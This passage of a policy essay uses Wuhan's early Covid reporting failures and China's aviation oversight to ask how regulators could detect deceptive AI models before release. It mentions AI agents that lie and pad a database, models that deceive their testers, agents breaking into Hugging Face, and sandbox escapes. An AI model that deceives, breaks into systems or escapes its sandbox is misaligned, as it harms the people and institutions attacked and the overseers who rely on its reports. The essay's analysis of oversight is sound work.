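| December 27, 2019 | A Guangzhou company had sequenced most of the virus and found it similar to SARS | It telephoned the hospital instead of sending the results |
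| December 30 | Wuhan's local disease control offices had counted 25 cases | Unknown insiders leaked two official notices; doctors warned colleagues online |
| January 1, 2020 | Several batches of test results had reached the authorities | A provincial official told a company to stop testing and destroy its samples |
| January 3 | More hospitals were seeing cases | Some of the first cases finally entered the national system; the National Health Commission ordered institutions not to publish |
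| January 11 | A team at Fudan University had identified the virus six days earlier | The team published its genome |
| January 20 | Experts had told Beijing that the situation was grim | A leading doctor confirmed on television that the disease spread between people |

Gao, whose agency ran the disease reporting system, learned of the outbreak from social media on December 30 (Yang 2026, *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?*). Yang, a political scientist, compares the system to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940.

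Hospitals could report directly to Beijing, but they also answered to local Party bureaucracies. Over the years they had come to defer to local health officials on troublesome infections, apparently to avoid embarrassing local leaders. On January 3, a district official told one hospital to report cases of this "special" disease only after superiors gave notice. The city also began counting only patients with a link to one seafood market, which excluded the cases that would have shown the disease was spreading from person to person.

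Politics was not the only cause. *Lessons from an active surveillance pilot* (Xiang, Song et al., 2019), published three months before the outbreak, describes a 2016 study of two hospitals in Anhui province. The study found 335 patients who met the definition of unknown pneumonia, none of whom the hospitals had reported to the national system. In 76 percent of interviews about these cases, the doctor responsible did not know that the system existed. Doctors who did know needed approval from a supervisor, a director and then an expert committee to report a case.

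But when the authorities removed those approvals during a bird flu outbreak in 2013 and let doctors report directly, they received 1,118 cases in five weeks, more than in the previous ten years. Laboratories could not keep up, so the authorities restored the old procedure. An AI regulator that asked every developer for every odd result would probably struggle to keep up too.

Ignorance of the system is a weaker explanation for what happened in Wuhan, because worried doctors there were already calling their local disease control offices. Local officials had the information and kept it out of the national network.

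According to Good Authority, the official story in Hubei is that those officials passed the information to the national CDC in time, and Nautilus reports that Wuhan's CDC notified its superiors on December 29. Even if these accounts are right, they don't explain the next three weeks. Swaine, a specialist on Chinese security policy, judges that the central authorities generally followed their crisis procedures to good effect, but counts the initial reporting as a major exception.

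The central government also contributed to the silence. The national health authority issued the January 3 order, and by then it knew about the outbreak. Yang adds that officials and experts interpreted good data too narrowly and underestimated the chance of human-to-human spread. So the theory that subordinates deceive a ruler who wants the truth explains only part of what happened. One study estimated that strong action a week earlier, in mid-January, could have cut infections by two-thirds.

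Some of the warnings that got through were leaks, and one of them misidentified the virus. A Beijing laboratory had mistakenly reported SARS in a patient's sample. Several doctors, including Li Wenliang, shared the result privately to protect their colleagues, and the authorities punished them for "spreading rumors". The mistaken result still alerted the public to a real danger. An engineer who reports that an AI agent lies may also get some details wrong. If officials punish her for that, the next engineer will probably wait until she is certain before reporting.

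### What China changed afterward

China has since tried to make disease warnings harder to block. Yang describes several changes that could be useful for AI:

- Officials may now use the strictest controls against a dangerous disease before anyone knows its cause.
- The law protects people who report in good faith and prohibits interference with reporting.
- The authorities collect signals from more sources, including fever clinics, online drug sales and public hotlines.
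- Since February 2026, people and institutions that first report a major outbreak can receive a reward.

None of these changes required a free press. AI regulators could copy the first by letting officials hold back a model whose deceptive behavior nobody can explain yet. They could copy the second to protect the engineer with the duplicate records, who currently has little assurance that she would keep her job.

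But China did not adopt the two most important laws until 2025, more than five years after the outbreak. Yang thinks China will probably handle the next new disease better. He still considers the uncertain first days the hardest test, because people who report bad news may continue to suffer for it.

### Why aviation is different

Chinese airlines had gone more than eleven years without a fatal crash when a China Eastern Boeing 737 hit a hillside in March 2022, killing all 132 people on board. Aviation officials have careers to protect too, and the same Party controls the press, but several features of flying make it harder for them to hide failures from each other.

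A plane crash leaves wreckage, missing passengers and flight recorders. American and European regulators certify the Boeing and Airbus planes that Chinese airlines mostly fly, and an airline that wants to land abroad has to satisfy the country it flies to. Aviation authorities in many countries also let crews report near misses confidentially, so the authorities can learn from a mistake before it kills anyone. It is hard to say how much each of these features contributes to China's aviation safety record.

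The China Eastern crash shows both the value and the limits of foreign involvement. Investigators sent the flight data recorder to a laboratory in Washington because the plane was American-made. The US National Transportation Safety Board released the data in May 2026 after a freedom of information request. AsiaOne's *US report China Eastern jet fuel supply was off* (2026) reports that both engines' fuel switches had moved to the cutoff position at cruising altitude. The board found no safety issues, and a former Australian investigator said in The Straits Times' *Probe into fatal China Eastern plane crash* that the crash looked like a "deliberate event". China has not confirmed this.

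China's aviation regulator has never published a full report on the China Eastern crash. When it refused an information request about the crash, it warned that disclosure could "endanger national security and social stability", according to Insurance Business' *Chinese authorities accused of cover-up over China Eastern crash*. Its secrecy kept the facts from bereaved families and from airlines that might have learned from them, but presumably not from the regulator itself, which led the investigation. The case therefore shows a lack of openness, but it doesn't show that the regulator failed to find out what happened.

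The aviation record is therefore the best evidence that closed oversight can work. It suggests that a regulator doesn't need publicity if reliable facts reach it through a channel the people at fault can't control.

| | Plane crash | New disease | Deceptive model before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it first looks | A disaster | An ordinary illness | A success |
| Who else has evidence | Foreign manufacturers and investigators | Other hospitals and laboratories, then other countries | Usually nobody outside the developer |
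| What record remains | Flight recorders built to survive | Patient files and samples | Logs that the developer controls and may delete |
| Who can hide it from the regulator | Almost nobody | Local officials, for a while | The developer, perhaps indefinitely |

By these measures, the engineer's problem is even harder than the one in Wuhan, because when an agent pads a database, the customer thinks everything is fine. People eventually notice a new disease because it makes them ill. In mid-January 2020, cases in Thailand and Japan gave Chinese officials a signal that nobody in Wuhan could suppress.

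AI becomes more like aviation after a model is released, particularly when the weights are open and private groups or foreign institutes can examine it. Regulators could also make the stage before release more like aviation by requiring a tamper-proof log, equivalent to a flight recorder, with a copy stored outside the company. Foreign governments could demand test results before letting Chinese AI agents run their hospitals or power grids, much as they do for aircraft.

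### The United States in 2026

American developers disclosed several break-ins by their AI agents in 2026, although no comprehensive federal law guaranteed that the public would learn of them. Colville writes that the Trump administration lets AI companies largely regulate themselves, so outside audits also depend mostly on the companies' consent.

The most informative case is the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face announced the breach before OpenAI published its account of what the agents had done. In August, METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a separate investigation of the agents' behavior. The public could therefore compare accounts from the victim, the developer and an outside evaluator.

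OpenAI could not have kept this incident quiet for long, because Hugging Face was free to talk about it. Colville considers both routes to the public less reliable in China, where companies report serious incidents to the authorities. A Chinese victim might still speak up, but it would have to consider how officials would react, and a newspaper might not be able to publish the story.

But American openness has large gaps. If Hugging Face had not noticed the intruders, the public would have depended on OpenAI's honesty to learn about them. The press has no more access to an unreleased American model than to a Chinese one, and when a model deceives its testers in a laboratory, there is no outside victim to report it. An American engineer with the same log could take it to a journalist, at some risk to her career, and the government could not order the newspaper to drop the story. A free press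 would give her a better chance of escalating her finding, but it would not have helped her detect the problem.

For that step, auditors matter more than journalists. A good auditor can run the database task a hundred times, read the logs and tell whether the behavior recurs or was a one-off. Neither country gives independent auditors a general right to do this before release, so the two differ less in detection than one would expect from their press laws.

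Chinese officials also benefit from American disclosure, as the internet regulator's warning about sandbox escapes suggests. In a newspaper for Party officials on September 30, Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's difficulties in controlling their agents. He warned of an AI disaster comparable to Chernobyl if the world continued to "cover up problems with information silos". Neither he nor the regulator could have learned as much if American companies had kept such incidents secret.

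### The case for closed oversight

Defenders of the Chinese approach can point out that a one-party state doesn't need a scandal to act. The CAC can keep a service off the market without persuading voters, shareholders or a court. An American company can release a model even after an auditor publishes an alarming report about it.

Wuhan also supports this argument. The authorities closed off a city of 11 million within days of public confirmation that the disease was spreading between people. According to Yang, the system can mobilize with great strength once the Party leadership decides that a threat is serious. But the leadership must first hear of the threat and believe it, and officials must know that a problem may exist before they can demand the right logs.

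China's leaders also have their own reasons to want control of AI. A Bloomberg column carried by The Korea Times describes Xi's interest in maintaining order as an opening for cooperation on risk. A party that puts political security first can hardly be comfortable with agents that ignore instructions, so there is good reason to expect the leadership to take loss of control seriously, even without sympathy for foreign safety researchers.

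People below the leadership, such as the engineer's manager or a local mayor, have other priorities. Leaders can also have reasons to discourage candor once they have committed to a policy. Yang argues that Beijing was slower to learn from Wuhan while it defended its zero-Covid strategy, whose legitimacy depended on emphasizing success. The national push to put AI agents into every industry could have the same effect.

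The best argument for closed oversight is that people may be more candid in private. A developer is more likely to hand over embarrassing logs if competitors, customers and hackers will never see them. CAICT's harsh but anonymous ratings of coding models may be an example.

Confidential reporting works only if people use the channel and the recipient is willing to listen. Wuhan's hospitals could report quickly and privately to Beijing, but they mostly deferred to local officials instead. When the Pentagon tried to reach its Chinese counterparts on a crisis line during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon, Beijing declined the call. The new American-Chinese channel for AI incidents could fail in the same way.

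China could add an outside check and keep much of the benefit of confidentiality by creating auditors who answer to neither the developers nor the industry ministry. These auditors would choose models for unannounced tests and report privately first. If nobody acted within 90 days, they could publish a summary that left out anything useful to attackers. The engineer could then call someone who gained nothing from the launch. The Party would find the right to publish hardest to accept, but without it an official could ignore her log.
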